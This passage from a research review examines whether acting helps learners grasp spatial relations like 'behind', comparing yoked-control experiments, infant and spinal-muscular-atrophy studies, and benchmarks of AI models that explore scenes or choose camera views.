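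Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to avoid this problem in an experiment with 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each person held a device that turned the distance to nearby objects into vibration, and a wooden bar joined the two devices. One person slid the bar from side to side while the other let their hand move with it. Both then judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. Across 60 trials per pair, the researchers found no evidence that the person in control did better. They could have missed a small advantage, and several participants said they had used strategies that did not depend on sensing space. Participants also received no feedback, so the experiment compares ways of perceiving an object more than ways of learning about one.

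### Babies and young children

Researchers cannot keep babies on a carousel for eight weeks, so studies of early childhood give weaker evidence about choice. They do show that babies can learn something about one object hiding another without much handling. In 2001, Susan Hespos and Renée Baillargeon reported experiments that relied on babies looking longer at events they don't expect. At four and a half months, when babies are only beginning to reach for things, they looked longer if a tall object almost vanished behind a short screen. They did not react the same way to a tall object almost vanishing inside a short container until about seven and a half months. But being hidden is not the same as being behind, and these babies had already spent months moving their eyes and heads.

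Handling an object can change how a child classifies it. Wellsby and Pexman (2014), in *Developing embodied cognition*, describe a study in which an experimenter showed two-year-olds an object called a "wug" and moved it either up and down or from side to side. Some children then moved it the same way, while others only watched. When asked for another wug, children who had moved the first one sideways chose an object that was stretched sideways, and children who had moved it up and down chose a taller one. Children who had only watched showed no such pattern. The children who moved the wug also spent more time with it, so moving it was not the only difference between the groups. Neither choice was more correct, so acting changed the category without making it more accurate. The study also tested a category based on shape rather than a spatial relation such as "behind."

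Moving about has a clearer link with spatial search. In one standard task, a baby finds a toy several times in one place and then watches someone hide it in another. Young babies often keep searching the original place. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews studies in which babies of eight and a half months made this mistake less often if they could crawl or had used a baby-walker. In a study of babies a month younger, those who had been moving about for less than four weeks did no better than those who had never done so.

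This kind of experience may not transfer well from one way of moving to another. When babies aged 8 to 14 months searched for toys in a large space, new walkers did as badly as new crawlers. Age may explain part of this result, since the study could not fully separate it from experience.

*First Steps into Language?* suggests that walking might help with "behind" by letting a child see the same two objects from several positions. Dutch children who walked earlier had better spatial language at 32 months, partly because they explored more. At 43 months, the age when a child started walking no longer predicted spatial language directly, but the two were still linked through exploration. Neither study assigned children to walk early, so something else about early walkers could explain the link. For example, parents may talk more about where things are when a child carries toys across a room.

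Studying children who cannot walk is a stronger test of whether walking is necessary. Rivière's group compared young children who had type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that severely weakens the muscles, with healthy children of the same age. The children with the disease had never crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair.

| Task | Children with the disease | Result |
|---|---|---|
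| Find an object under one of several cups after the tray has made a half turn | 12, aged 21 to 36 months | No difference |
| Find an object after hidden movements among three places | 14, aged 20 to 36 months | Better than the healthy children |
| Understand and use French words for spatial relations | 12, aged 24 to 37 months | Equal at understanding, better at using |

In the language study, *Early locomotion and the development of spatial language*, the advantage was especially clear for "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions for young children. This is the most direct evidence about these two words among the comparisons here, and it counts strongly against the idea that a child must walk to learn them.

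The children could still act in other ways, such as sitting, turning their heads and reaching for a cup, and adults presumably carried them around. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière suggest that they also learned to get adults to move things for them, which would give them good reason to master spatial words. A child who says "the ball is behind the chair" and sees someone fetch it has in a sense chosen an action that somebody else carried out. These children may also have paid closer attention to their surroundings. The groups were small, and the researchers warn that the brains of children with the disease may develop differently.

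### A still picture against a moving agent

Computer experiments can match learners much more closely than studies of children can. Hill and colleagues, whose agents also learned to lift and place objects, compared an agent with an image classifier whose network differed only in its final layer. Both received instructions such as "find a red ball" and a scene with two objects. The agent had to move to the correct object and bump into it. The classifier saw only the first picture of each episode and had to answer "left" or "right". Some combinations of colour and shape never appeared in training.

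| Learner | Training combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one still picture | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Agent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent's advantage is large, but the experiment doesn't show that it came from control. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles as it approached, which the researchers compare to data augmentation, the practice of altering existing training examples to make more. It also learned from rewards, while the classifier learned from labelled answers. The experiment lacked a classifier trained on all the pictures an agent had seen along the way. If that classifier also scored close to 1.00, the richer views would explain the result. PixelWorld's comparison with a still-image network leaves the same question open, and neither experiment tested "behind".

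### Acting during the test

Several recent studies let a trained model look around before it answers. In *ESI-BENCH* (2026), Hong, Liu and colleagues gave models 3,081 tasks in simulated buildings. Most of the tasks are hard to solve from the starting position, but the model can walk, turn, look and handle objects for up to 30 steps. For example, it might check whether a chestnut is in a glass by looking from above, going behind the glass, picking it up or pouring it out.

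The researchers compared this with giving the model one picture, or 30 pictures from a randomly chosen route. They also gave it the pictures from a route designed to reveal the answer, without letting it move. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 answered correctly in four kinds of task.

| Task | One picture | 30 pictures, random route | Model explores | Pictures from the designed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
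| Objects partly hidden by others | 30.5% | 32.6% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| Whether one thing is inside another | 47.5% | 40.0% | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Whether objects stand in a line | 47.9% | 44.6% | 67.0% | 77.7% |
| Whether objects touch | 60.8% | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.2% |

Exploring worked much better than watching a random route, even though the random route supplied plenty of pictures, but watching a well-designed route worked best. In the containment task, however, GPT-5 scored 42.5% whether it explored or watched the random route, and 95.0% with pictures from the designed route. For these models, the advantage of acting lay in getting informative views, which a recording can also supply if whoever made it knew where to look.

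People given the same freedom to explore as the models answered 80.0% of the questions about partly hidden objects correctly. Hong and colleagues found that people looked for viewpoints that might prove them wrong. Models tended to settle on an answer early and move in directions that gave them more of the same view.

In *Theory of Space* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that exploring could even be a disadvantage. A model explored three connected rooms containing 12 objects for up to 20 steps, then answered questions about the layout. In another condition, it instead received pictures collected by a simple program that turned all the way round at each stopping point.

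| Model, using pictures | After exploring by itself | After receiving the program's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.6% | 43.1% |

On questions about the compass direction and distance from one object to another, GPT-5.2 scored 40.0% after exploring and 47.3% with the program's pictures. It tended to go straight to any door it found, leaving the room half explored. The program needed about nine steps to cover the rooms, while GPT-5.2 took 17 on average.

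The program and the model received different views, so this is not a yoked control. The apparent conflict with *ESI-BENCH* comes from the different comparison routes. Exploring beat a random route in one study and lost to a systematic route in the other, so both results depended on the quality of the views.

Choosing camera positions can also help a model control a robot. In *VABench*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had general-purpose models steer a simulated robot arm through 280 test scenes. Qwen3.8-max succeeded in 57.5% of scenes when it could also choose its camera views, but in only 27.9% when it instead received five fixed views at every step. Three other models also did better when they chose their views. The largest drop was in putting a cube in a bowl, where Qwen's success fell from 85% to 5% with fixed views. However, only the model that chose its views could move the camera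 closer in small steps, so the gap may come more from better pictures of the right spot than from the act of choosing them.

None of these three studies trained the models, so they show what an agent gains by looking around before it answers or while it works, but not whether exploring would teach it spatial relations it could use later.

### Training a model to choose its views

In *Active Exploring like a Pigeon*, Deng, Zhang and Qi (2026) trained a model to explore a set of stored photographs rather than a room. Each question comes with up to four views of a scene and a written description of how the viewpoints are related. A typical question is which direction the camera moved between two views. The model requests one picture at a time, uses it to update a map of the objects and cameras, and answers when it decides it has enough information.

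The researchers first trained the model on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = c × [c + w × (V + M + S)]

where c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and w is a weight. V scores how relevant the chosen pictures were, M scores the map, and S is the share of the model's written statements about the scene that hold true on its map. Some of those statements are relative to a viewpoint, for example that one object is to the left of another as seen from view 4. Because c multiplies everything, a model that draws a good map but answers wrongly earns nothing.

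On a test of 1,050 questions, the finished model scored 80.5%, compared with 75.2% for the best earlier method, which received all the pictures at once. Most of the gain came from 200 questions in which the camera turned on the spot, so the views hardly overlapped. On these questions, the researchers compared active and passive versions of the model that had the same training.

| Training | All pictures at once | Pictures chosen one by one |
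|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 27.5% | 38.5% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 51.0% | 85.0% |

Random guessing would score about 36% on these questions, so one model in the upper row does worse than chance and the other does about as well as chance. The lower row is better evidence that training a model to choose its views can help.

The reason acting helped is less clear. The passive model received every picture the active one could ask for, so the active model did not gain by seeing more. It may have gained by studying the pictures one at a time, or from a reward for relevant choices, which the passive model presumably could not receive because it had nothing to choose. Deng and colleagues also tried a version that fetched unseen pictures without selecting them for relevance. It did worse than the full version, especially when it could fetch only one to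 three pictures, which suggests that good choices matter when views are limited. Giving a yoked model the same pictures in the same order would show whether the model had to make the choices itself.

The skill barely carried over to moving around. When the researchers tested the model without further training on finding objects in a simulated home, its average success rate rose only from 6.3% to 6.7%. It improved on basic instructions but failed every task that required common sense or an understanding of complicated language.

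### Which claims do these comparisons test?

The table classifies the comparisons by when the learner acted and which claim about acting they address.

| Comparison | When the learner acted | Yoked? | Claim addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kittens on the carousel | While learning | Yes, but the partner may have attended less | Necessity and benefit, for acting on depth |
| Children who could not walk | While learning, but without walking | No | Necessity of walking, for "in front of" and "behind" |
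| Crawling, walking and moving the wug | While learning | No | Benefit, for search, spatial language and categories |
| Froese and Ortiz-Garin's pairs | During the test | Yes | Neither, since nobody was taught anything |
| Hill and colleagues' agent | While learning and during the test | No | Benefit, for colours and shapes |
| *ESI-BENCH*, *Theory of Space*, *VABench* | During the test | No | Neither, since the models were not trained |
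| Deng and colleagues' model | While learning and during the test | No, but with matched training | Benefit, for directions between views |

None of these experiments tested "behind" with a yoked comparison. The study of children who could not walk tested the word without yoked partners, and the carousel experiment used yoked partners but tested reactions to depth. Simulated agents would make such a comparison fairly easy. Researchers could, for example, yoke a second agent to Lin and colleagues' agent, which trains on "behind", and then test both from new viewpoints, with shapes that neither had been trained on in that relation.
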